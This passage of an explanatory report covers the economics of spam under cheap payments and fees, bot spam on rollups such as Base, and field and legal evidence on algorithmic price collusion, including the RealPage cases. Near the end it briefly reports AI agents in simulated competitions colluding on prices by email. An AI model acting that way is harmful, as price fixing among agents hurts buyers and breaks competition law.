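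Capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle. Solana's *Payment Channels* reports a load test in which 100,000 wallets made more than a million channel payments a second. Actual use is much harder to establish, because Ling and colleagues' count of payments on Base includes only what reaches the blockchain, not individual vouchers.

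## Spam when requests and transactions are cheap

An attacker can jam a payment channel because the attacker pays nothing for failed payments, and cheap requests similarly let senders flood other services. A sender keeps going as long as the expected gain from one more request exceeds its cost. If one request in 10,000 earns $5, each request is worth $0.0005 on average. Ten million requests would then bring in $5,000. They would cost $1,000 at $0.0001 each, leaving a profit of $4,000, but $10,000 at $0.001 each, leaving a loss of $5,000.

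A price of a tenth of a cent would therefore stop this sender. It would not stop a sender who earned $50 per response, because the spam would still be profitable, or one who could get somebody else to pay.

### Paying with computation

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed limiting junk email by making the sender's computer solve a moderately hard puzzle for each email, rather than by charging money. The puzzle would depend on the message, the time and the recipient's address, so a solution for one recipient would not work for another. In one example, solving the puzzle takes ten seconds and checking the answer takes a hundredth of a second. Somebody who writes a few emails a day would hardly notice the delay, but a computer working around the clock could send only 8,640 a day. Recipients could exempt their regular correspondents, and legitimate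 bulk mailers could pay a fee to skip the puzzles.

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how hard proof-of-work puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per message. At a response rate of 0.003 percent, that came to about $33 per sale, which advertisers could still afford because a single mortgage lead was worth $50. At that price, a computer that cost $1 a day to run and had to earn its owner another $1 would need to send 2,000 messages a day. Each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds to keep the computer below that number.

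The average computer sent about 60 ordinary emails a day, and the limit was 33 times that. Laurie and Clayton estimated that this margin would fall to about eight times the average because spammers would buy fast machines. Many spammers also used hijacked computers, whose owners paid for the hardware and electricity. If spammers controlled a million of these, keeping spam to 1 percent of legitimate email would require a limit of 250 messages a day per machine, with puzzles that took almost six minutes each.

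That limit is only about four times the average, and some honest people send much more than average. At a large British internet provider, 1.56 percent of customers exceeded four times the average on a typical weekday. The problem was worse when measured hourly, because spammers' computers run all day while many people turn theirs on only to send a batch of messages. The stricter limit would have inconvenienced 13 percent of customers.

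According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, suggested requiring proof of work only for messages that a filter flags as possible spam. This would spare most honest senders the work, but only if the filter did not flag their messages.

### Paying the recipient

A puzzle uses the sender's electricity, and the recipient's only benefit is fewer messages. A payment can also compensate the recipient, and Dwork and Naor noted that the fee for bulk mail could go to the people who received it.

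Suppose a data seller spends 0.02 cents answering each request for a price quote. If the sender must also solve a puzzle that costs 0.02 cents, together they spend 0.04 cents on a request that may not lead to a sale. If the sender pays the seller 0.02 cents instead, the seller breaks even however many requests arrive. At any higher price, the seller profits even from useless requests and can use the money to add capacity.

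x402 quotes are usually free. A fee of a tenth of a cent per quote would stop the sender in the first example, but an agent that compared 100 sellers would pay ten cents before buying a one-cent figure. Sellers could deduct the fee from the purchase, but the agent buys from only one of them and would lose the other 99 fees. Like the busiest email users, a careful shopper sends many requests and can look much like a spammer. Sellers could avoid most of these requests by publishing their prices in a catalogue.

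### A fee that follows demand

Blockchains have charged for scarce capacity for years, so they offer the best evidence on how automated senders respond to a price. Ethereum, one of the largest, measures computing work in units called gas, and a simple transfer uses 21,000 of them. Fees are usually quoted in gwei, or billionths of an ether, the network's currency.

Roughgarden (2020), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, analyzed the fee rule that Ethereum later adopted, known as EIP-1559. Every transaction in a block pays a base fee for each unit of gas. After each block, the software sets the next base fee from the amount of gas the block used and a target:

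new fee = old fee × (1 + ⅛ × (gas used − target) / target).

A block can hold up to twice the target, so the fee rises by 12.5 percent after a full block and falls by 12.5 percent after an empty one. If someone kept every block full, the fee would more than triple after ten blocks and be over 100 times higher after 40.

The network destroys the base fee because a block's producer, if paid the fee, could secretly refund it to favored users. Users who want an earlier place can tip the producer. Roughgarden concluded that no fee rule was likely to lower average fees much, because persistently high fees come from a shortage of capacity. A good rule mainly makes fees easier to predict and gives block space to the users who value it most.

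However, this rule offers little protection against spam when capacity is plentiful. While blocks stay below the target, the base fee keeps falling toward zero, so a spammer can send many transactions for almost nothing as long as they fit below the target. *Solving Spam, State Bloat, and Fee Volatility with a Single Parameter* argues that Ethereum therefore needs a minimum fee, because each increase in capacity makes the target harder to reach.

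### Bidding wars between trading bots

Trading bots on Ethereum were already competing for early places in a block before the network adopted this rule. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder et al., 2019) describes one contest from November 2018. Someone had offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably by mistyping. A bot could make about $267 by buying the token at the normal price and selling it to that person in the same transaction.

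Two bots detected the opportunity and submitted 85 bids in less than 14 seconds. Each bid replaced the same bot's previous one and usually offered a higher fee. The bids started at about 25 gwei per unit of gas. The winning bid was 134 gwei and cost the winner about $5. The loser's transaction failed but still cost about $1.50 in gas. Both bots kept raising their bids after the winning one, up to 8,856 gwei. At that price, the winner's transaction would have cost about one ether in fees, more than the 0.79 ether it earned.

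Only two of the 85 bids reached the blockchain. The others still passed through the network that carries pending transactions but took no space in the block.

Across 138,948 of these trades, the median winning bot kept 65 percent of its revenue after fees. Most winners had no competition, but winners of contested auctions also kept most of their revenue on average. Daian and colleagues suspected that the bots, without any agreement, were cooperating to keep down the fees they paid for a place in a block. This would be tacit collusion among buyers at the expense of the miners who produced the blocks.

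### When spam pays for itself

The bots in that auction could see each other's bids and the orders they were competing for. Many newer networks hide pending transactions to protect users, so a bot often cannot see an opportunity until it is too late. The bot can instead send transactions that check prices when they run, trade if they find a profitable gap, and otherwise do nothing. When fees are low, it can afford to send them all day.

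Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) measured traffic from speculative bots on rollups, which are blockchains that process transactions separately and rely on Ethereum for security. Base, which carries most x402 payments, is one of them. On several rollups, the bots used more than half of the gas. They paid a much smaller share of the fees, about 9 percent on OP Mainnet and 14 percent on Base.

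One of these bots made 12 cents from a successful trade on Base and paid 2 cents in fees for it. It sent about 350 failed transactions for each successful one, so it would have made a profit only if each failure cost less than about 0.03 cents. Together, the attempts used about 132 million units of gas to complete a trade that needs as little as 200,000.

Adding capacity to Base did little for other users at first. Its throughput grew from 15 million to about 26 million units of gas per second between November 2024 and February 2025, but the amount left after subtracting spam stayed at about 12 million. That remainder began to grow after February, as speculative trading slowed. Flashbots develops auctions meant to replace this kind of probing, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. But *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* found a similar pattern in the first quarter of 2025, when circular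 trades and attempts at them used 51 percent of gas on Base, 55 percent on Optimism and only 7 percent on Arbitrum.

Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, explain how many attempts bots should make. Suppose one user's trade creates a price gap worth *V*, and *S* bot transactions land in random order in the same block. The user's trade is equally likely to fall in any of *S* + 1 positions among them. In all but one of these, at least one bot comes after it and can take the profit. The bots together therefore earn *V* × *S*/(*S* + 1) on average, or *V*/(*S* + 1) per attempt. They keep adding attempts until this equals the cost *c* of one attempt, which gives

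*S* = *V*/*c* − 1.

If the gap is worth $1, the bots make 499 attempts when each costs 0.2 cents and 49 when each costs 2 cents, spending almost the whole dollar on fees either way. Raising the fee tenfold therefore removes about nine-tenths of the spam, but some remains until one attempt costs about as much as the gap is worth.

*Timing Games* (Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) studies a different model, in which bots choose when to act and learn about an opportunity only after a delay. According to an online summary of the paper, total spam is roughly *V*/*c* with two or more competitors. Flashbots found that two operators produced more than 80 percent of the spam on Base. The *Timing Games* result implies that replacing them with 20 smaller operators would not reduce the total.

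### Minimum fees and faster auctions

Base introduced a minimum fee in December 2025. Its *Configuration Changelog* shows a tenfold increase by early February, and the fee rose again later that month. Wang and colleagues compared gas use before and after each increase.

| Minimum fee per unit of gas | Change in spam gas | Change in other gas | Spam's share of all gas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0002 gwei (December) | −40% | +9% | 27% → 17% |
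| 0.0005 gwei (December) | −55% | +19% | 23% → 10% |
| 0.001 gwei (January) | +104% | −6% | 6% → 12% |
| 0.002 gwei (February) | +48% | −6% | 10% → 15% |
| 0.005 gwei (February) | −20% | −3% | 12% → 10% |

Spam rose after two of the five increases, possibly because unstable token prices created larger gaps for bots to exploit. This is consistent with the formula, because more valuable opportunities can outweigh a higher cost per attempt. From March to June 2026, spam mostly stayed below 10 percent of gas. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure*, a summary of the same research, reports that spam used about a quarter of gas throughout 2025.

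Arbitrum doubled its minimum fee in January 2026. Over the next 90 days, spam gas fell by 23 percent and other gas by 16 percent, so some of the drop in spam probably reflects lower activity overall. Three short-lived bot contracts produced 45 percent of Arbitrum's spam gas in February. With so few operators, one new bot can hide the effect of a fee for weeks.

Limiting capacity also reduces spam, but it hurts other users more. When Base cut its target for gas use by 29 percent in June 2025, the gas used by spam fell by 34 percent and the gas used by other transactions fell by 24 percent.

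Changing how transactions were ordered had a less obvious effect. In July 2025, Base began dividing each two-second block into ten parts and fixing the order within each part as it went. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) compared the four weeks before the change with the four weeks after. The number of bots that searched broadly for opportunities fell from 782 to 157, because their heavy transactions were less likely to fit into the early parts of a block. Yet their failed attempts rose slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million, as the average bot sent more than four times as many per week. From June 2025 to February 2026, these bots made 23 percent of the successful trades and 95 percent of the spam.

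The same change made winning cheaper for the bots that competed on fees. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) compared these bots with equally active accounts that did not compete for trades and estimated that the faster auctions cut the bots' priority fees by 59 percent. Prices have less time to move in a shorter auction, so there is less profit to bid for. The share of all transactions that failed rose from 7.8 to 11.4 percent between June and August, but the researchers could not determine whether the auctions caused this. Arbitrum voted in September 2026 to adopt similar auctions with rounds of 125 milliseconds.

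Auctions can replace blind attempts more directly. Flashbots proposes letting bots examine pending trades inside protected hardware that prevents them from leaking the data or jumping ahead of the user. The bots could then find an opportunity before bidding for the place right behind the user's trade. Wang and colleagues also discuss removing failed attempts before they enter a block, which saves block space but may move the spam to whoever does the filtering.

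### What bot spam costs an agent's payment

Flashbots warns that the higher fees that bots cause could price out "agentic micropayments". A minimum fee meant to stop the bots could do the same. Suppose an agent's stablecoin payment uses 100,000 units of gas and one ether costs $3,000. At Base's minimum of 0.005 gwei per unit of gas, the network fee is 0.15 cents. That is 15 percent of a one-cent purchase and more than the full price of a purchase that costs a tenth of a cent.

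Charging by gas is still better for honest users than a flat charge per message would be. One failed bot transaction that Flashbots examined used 2.6 million units of gas, so at the same minimum gas price it would cost 3.9 cents, 26 times the fee for the agent's payment. A ten-second puzzle, by contrast, takes just as long for a personal letter as for an advertisement. Agents can also reduce the fee per purchase by settling many purchases together, but a bot looking for a price gap on the blockchain has to run each attempt there.

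### Charging crawlers and directory listings

Websites face a similar choice with crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI systems. A charge per visit, such as Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl, compensates the site and discourages useless traffic. Suppose a page costs 0.01 cents to serve and the site charges 0.1 cents. An agent that needs the page to answer a customer's question will probably pay, but a crawler that copies everything on a one-in-10,000 chance that a page will be worth $5 will not, because the average page is worth only 0.05 cents to it. If the crawler copied a million pages for free, serving them would cost the site $100. If it paid, the site would make $900 in profit.

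The charge works only if the site can tell crawlers from people. A crawler that successfully poses as an ordinary browser pays nothing, so the site would be charging the crawlers that identify themselves, which cause it the least trouble.

Directories of agent services could charge for each listing, and a small fee might be enough to deter near-identical listings like those in Coinbase's x402 catalogue. The two addresses with the most listings there had earned only about 11.5 cents per listing, so a one-time fee of 25 cents for each would have cost them more than twice their income. An honest seller with one service would hardly notice the fee, so the margin here looks much wider than the factor of four to eight that Laurie and Clayton found for email. The fee would not deter a seller that gained enough from looking busy.

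Refunding the fee after a seller's first sale would weaken the fee, because a seller can buy from itself for a fraction of a cent. Requiring sales to several unrelated customers before a refund would be safer, but the directory would then have to detect Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts controlled by one party.

### When someone else pays

Fees and computational puzzles also fail to deter senders who use someone else's money or computers. Spammers would have solved the puzzles on hijacked computers, and a thief with an agent's wallet key could similarly spend its principal's money. But stolen money may support less spam than stolen computation, because a prepaid wallet runs out, while a hijacked computer can keep solving puzzles until its owner notices.

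Some subsidies are deliberate. x402 facilitators usually pay the network fee, so a minimum fee on Base reaches the sender only if the facilitator passes it on. On the assumptions above, Coinbase would lose money on each payment, because its flat charge of 0.1 cents is less than the minimum network fee of 0.15 cents. A facilitator might accept that loss to attract developers, but it would also be paying for any spam they sent.

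Spam imposes costs on other people that the fee does not cover. Every computer that keeps a full copy of a blockchain must process the failed attempts, and companies that index the data must store them. Wang and colleagues report that Etherscan and other indexing services announced they would end free access to Base data because high transaction volumes had made it too expensive. Developers who had sent no spam therefore lost a free service. A higher fee on Base would not by itself pay the indexing companies to restore it.

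## Algorithmic pricing in real markets and in court

AI agents' payments are too concentrated among a few parties to show whether sellers collude. But petrol stations, online shops and landlords have used software to set prices for years, and economists have measured the results. None of their studies covers sellers run by language models.

Higher margins after a firm adopts pricing software do not prove collusion, because the software may estimate demand better, respond faster to rivals, or use data that competitors have pooled. The field studies differ mainly in which of these explanations they can rule out.

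### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations adopted it or when. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred adoption from abrupt changes in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its price. They found that most of these abrupt changes occurred around the time the software spread.

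A station might adopt software because it expects its local market to change, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. The study therefore relied on adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters, since stations tend to get the software after their headquarters adopts it, regardless of local conditions.

Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, according to a 2021 version of the study. In an earlier working paper, Assad and the same co-authors estimated an average rise of 9 percent. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software, but they rose by 28 percent when both did, enough to turn a margin of 8 cents a liter into about 10 cents.

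Better demand estimates probably do not explain the effect, because they should have helped stations without competitors too. The effect seems to depend on how two programs respond to each other. The researchers could not see which software each station used. The two stations' programs may have learned separately to avoid undercutting each other, or one supplier may have recommended high prices to both. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the possibility that a software supplier coordinates the firms that use its product.

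### Online sellers

Repricing tools for online shops often follow simple rules, such as "charge one cent less than the cheapest rival, but never less than $10". In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Leon Musolff studied online sellers that started using such tools. Competition increased at first, with adopters cutting their prices by about 17 percent and market prices falling by about 10 percent.

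The companies that make these tools then developed "resetting" rules, which regularly raise a seller's price to try to get rivals to raise theirs. Suppose two sellers have undercut each other down to $10, and one jumps to $15 at three in the morning. The other's rule is still to charge one cent less than its rival, so it moves to $14.99. They then undercut each other again until the next reset. The second seller chose its rule to win customers, but the rule also makes it much less risky for the first seller to raise its price.

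In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent after a seller adopted a resetting rule. In a market that experienced both average effects, prices would end up almost exactly where they started. In Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle would equal the monopoly price. Such cycles were fairly rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool.

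Resetting works without confidential data. The Sling notes that Amazon repricing tools do not obviously share sensitive information, yet their makers advertise that the tools "avoid price wars". Sellers of x402 services could do the same because their quotes are public.

Prices can also rise without collusion when one seller reprices faster than another. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) found that online retailers differ in how often they change prices and whether they respond automatically to rivals, and modeled how these differences affect competition.

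Suppose two data sellers have no costs. Each sells 84 requests, minus one for every cent of its own price, plus one for every two cents of its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, the competitive price is 56 cents. Now suppose one sets its price each morning and the other's software responds immediately. The slower seller knows that its rival will match part of any price increase, so it expects to lose fewer customers by raising its price than it would if both set prices at the same time.

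| | Slower seller's price | Faster seller's price | Slower seller's profit | Faster seller's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both set prices at once | 56¢ | 56¢ | $31.36 | $31.36 |
| One responds immediately | 60¢ | 57¢ | $31.50 | $32.49 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 84¢ | 84¢ | $35.28 | $35.28 |

Both sellers gain from the difference in speed, although each is only maximizing its own profit. An investigator who compared their prices with the one-round competitive price would find both too high and might wrongly suspect collusion. In the German duopolies, however, margins did not rise when only one station adopted the software, so a difference in speed probably does not explain the increase there.

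Coordination can even lower prices. Sellers on shopping platforms also bid for advertising, and *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) models software that learns to bid less, which reduces sellers' costs and can reduce prices. In the study's e-commerce data, the association between algorithm use and price was more negative when buyers found it harder to compare offers. This fits the model but does not prove that the software lowered prices.

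### Apartment rents

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate these explanations. It combines data on American apartment rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 with records of which management companies used pricing software. By 2019, companies using the software managed about a third of the apartments in the data. Until 2017, YieldStar, from the Texas company RealPage, and its rival LRO dominated the market for this software.

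The software clearly made rents more responsive to demand. During the 2008–2010 recession, adopters charged less than similar buildings and filled more apartments, while during the recovery they charged more and filled fewer. The lower rents during the recession are hard to explain by collusion, which should have raised them.

Neighborhood comparisons, however, suggested coordination. Where more buildings used the same program, adopters charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Strong local demand would have raised rents too, but it should have reduced vacancies. The share of buildings using the other program had no clear effect.

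Higher costs could still explain that pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim ran a more formal test on ten cities:

1. They estimated how renters respond when each building changes its rent.
2. They calculated the markup each building would charge if it maximized its own profit, and the markup if all users of the same program maximized their combined profit.
3. They subtracted each markup from the actual rent to get two estimates of the building's cost.
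4. They checked which estimates behaved more like real costs. Unexplained changes in a building's costs should not depend on how many similar buildings compete with it.

For 2009 to 2017, the test favored the model in which users of the same program maximize their combined profit, and this held for both programs. It found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. RealPage bought LRO at the end of 2017 but kept the two systems separate, and the test for full coordination among all their users in 2018 and 2019 was inconclusive.

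The estimated effect was $25 per apartment per month in 2019. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper's annual total of $1.5 billion does not match its monthly figure.

Calder-Wang and Kim could not examine the software, so they do not know how the coordination arose. The software may have measured demand incorrectly. By their estimates, a building that raises its rent by 1 percent on its own loses about 3.3 percent of its renters, but if every building in the data did so, they would lose only 1.3 percent. In the simplest pricing model, the best margin as a share of price is one divided by that number, which gives 31 percent for a single building and 77 percent for all of them together. If the software measured demand while many buildings were raising rents at once, it could use the 1.3 percent figure for a single building and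 recommend rents that were far too high.

The test also doesn't fully separate collusion from the effects of pooled data. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate them. The method calculates which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords shared information in any way but never punished each other for undercutting. If no plausible cost fits, information sharing alone cannot explain the rents. The preliminary abstract gives no results.

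Limited capacity may explain why the estimated markup is fairly small. In a PYMNTS article, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that a nearly full building cannot take many renters from a more expensive rival, so the rival has less to gain from coordinating with it. They apply the same reasoning to cloud computing. Stored data has no capacity limit, so coordination might be more profitable there.

| Evidence | What it argues against | What could still explain high prices |
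| --- | --- | --- |
| Assad and colleagues, petrol | Better demand estimates alone, or a difference in speed | Learned collusion or a shared supplier |
| *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, online shops | The idea that sellers need private data to raise prices | Tacit collusion or each seller's independent choice of rules |
| Brown and MacKay, online retail | The idea that high prices require collusion | Different repricing speeds, though the model does not show how often |
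| Calder-Wang and Kim, rents | More responsive pricing alone | Collusion, pooled data or errors in measuring demand |

### Why competition law looks for an agreement

The main American law against collusion, section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Tacit collusion involves no agreement, so courts treat it as lawful parallel conduct. A practical reason for this is that sellers can obey an order to stop discussing prices but could hardly obey one to ignore a rival's public price.

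Courts can infer a hidden agreement from "plus factors", such as conduct that would hurt a firm unless its competitors cooperated. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) suggests that one such factor could be a firm accepting less accurate predictions from its software so that its prices match a rival's more closely. This choice would make little sense if the firm expected to compete.

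A shared software supplier can connect firms that never speak to each other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. Each firm's contract with the supplier is an agreement, but a price-fixing case usually also needs evidence, beyond their use of the same product, that the firms understood they were acting together. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a 2025 case about Las Vegas hotels, a federal appeals court ruled that the hotels' separate licenses for the same pricing software did not by themselves restrain trade.

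A court that accepts that firms may have coordinated must still decide how strictly to judge them. Ordinary price fixing is illegal "per se", whatever its effects. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs the harm to competition against possible benefits. In the renters' case against RealPage, the court chose the rule of reason. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court did so partly because landlords had joined at different times, did not communicate directly and did not always follow the software. Other courts have treated similar claims differently.

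### The RealPage settlements

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment companies in late 2022, and the Justice Department filed its own case in August 2024. The government alleged that RealPage used landlords' confidential data to reduce competition between them. The department and RealPage proposed a settlement on November 24, 2025. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, a law firm's analysis, explains that it has separate data rules for making recommendations and for training the software. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* and Connect CRE describe the main terms:

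- RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends current rents.
- Some of the data it uses for training must be at least a year old.
- Its models may not estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state.
- It must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned the rents of competing users.
- It must stop surveying landlords for sensitive information and accept a court-appointed monitor.

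RealPage paid no penalty to the government and admitted no wrongdoing. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court approved separate settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters in October 2026. That is about three and a half months of the markup Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for 2019, although the settlements and the estimate cover different apartments and periods.

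Neither settlement required a final ruling on whether the software broke the law, and other cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states wants to pursue its own antitrust claims. A judge in the District of Columbia has canceled a March 2027 trial date in the city's lawsuit, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

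### New laws in California and New York

California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, covers every industry. The California Division of Petroleum Market Oversight's notice to petrol companies, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), quotes the law's main provisions. The law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing another party to adopt the price it recommends.

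Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* points out that the definition includes public data. But meeting the definition is not enough for a violation, which still requires a conspiracy or coercion. A complaint now needs only to make a conspiracy plausible and does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This procedural change may be the bigger one, because it makes it easier to start a case and obtain the defendant's internal records. Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reports that, according to legislative staff, the law does not affect businesses using their own pricing software.

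New York's law goes further but covers only residential rents. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7882* (2025) targets software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning it collects data from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or similar terms. The law treats landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents based on such recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement, so the state need not prove that they agreed among themselves. It took effect on December 15, 2025, according to Rosen's *Algorithmic Pricing* (2025).

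RealPage sued to block New York's law. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the company describes its product as advice and argues that New York has made it illegal to give or receive rental recommendations. By February 2026, the state had asked the court to dismiss the case, and RealPage was opposing dismissal on free-speech grounds (Law360, *RealPage, Inc. v. James*).

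### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Competition law in the EU and the UK covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. The EU's highest court applied this idea to shared software in 2016, in a case about Eturas, a Lithuanian travel-booking system. The system's operator had told travel agencies that it would cap their online discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves, such as by objecting publicly.

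The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm, much as it is for an employee. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority fined an online poster seller in 2016 for agreeing with a rival that neither would undercut the other on Amazon. People made the agreement, and the sellers used repricing software to carry it out. Neither the European nor the British approach clearly covers programs that keep prices high by responding independently to public prices.

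### Sellers that rent the same model

Price-fixing law is easiest to apply to agents when they exchange messages. If real firms' agents agreed on prices by email, as agents did in the simulated vending competition, the emails would be ordinary evidence of price fixing. An American court might still have to decide whether a firm had agreed to a deal that only its software discussed.

A pricing service that collected private sales data from competing sellers and recommended prices to all of them would resemble RealPage. A general language model differs because two sellers can rent the same model without either one's sales data reaching the other, and the developer may not know that they compete. In Lee's experiments, mixing models did not reduce collusion on average, so a shared model may matter less than shared data. A shared model would be weak evidence of an agreement, like the hotels' shared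 software.

The RealPage remedy would also have little effect on many x402 sellers. In a judgment covering a company in the apartment business, the Justice Department treats the rents tenants actually agreed to pay as competitively sensitive information. The closest equivalent for an x402 seller is its completed payments, which are already public, although batched payments reveal less. Rivals can therefore detect some secret discounts without sharing information, which makes high prices easier to sustain under the repeated-pricing condition.

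California's definition could cover two sellers that use the same model to read rivals' prices, but they would break the law only if they conspired or coerced someone. A marketplace that hid sellers for refusing its recommended price might be a more likely target. New York's law would not apply in either case, since neither involves housing.

### Whether agents need new rules

*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that rules aimed at collusion are too narrow, because one firm with a better pricing algorithm can raise market prices without colluding. MacKay and Brown made a similar point in a letter to the UK competition authority. In the example with two data sellers, requiring both to update prices at the same fixed times would return the price to 56 cents.

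But such a rule could also prevent useful price changes. Online sellers initially cut prices when they adopted repricing tools, and landlords with pricing software reduced rents faster in a recession. A seller of computing time might need to raise its price within seconds when demand exceeds capacity. A general ban on high prices would be even harder to apply, because a seller would need to know what the competitive price would have been to tell whether its own price was legal.

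Existing law may be enough to deal with the clearest abuses. The Justice Department obtained limits on RealPage's data and features under the Sherman Act of 1890. In *AB 325* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee said the bill clarified that using a shared algorithm to fix prices was already illegal. Software suppliers may also have reasons to recommend competitive prices. Calder-Wang and Kim cite Joseph Harrington's argument that recommending high prices could discourage firms from adopting the software. But they add that a supplier with many users could keep those users by making coordination more profitable.

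Existing law is weakest where separate agents keep prices high using only public information. Field evidence that language-model sellers do this would strengthen the case for restricting how they set prices. An easier first step would be to require larger sellers to keep their agents' instructions, messages and pricing records. These records could show reasoning that payment data do not, such as the notes about price wars in Fish and colleagues' experiment.
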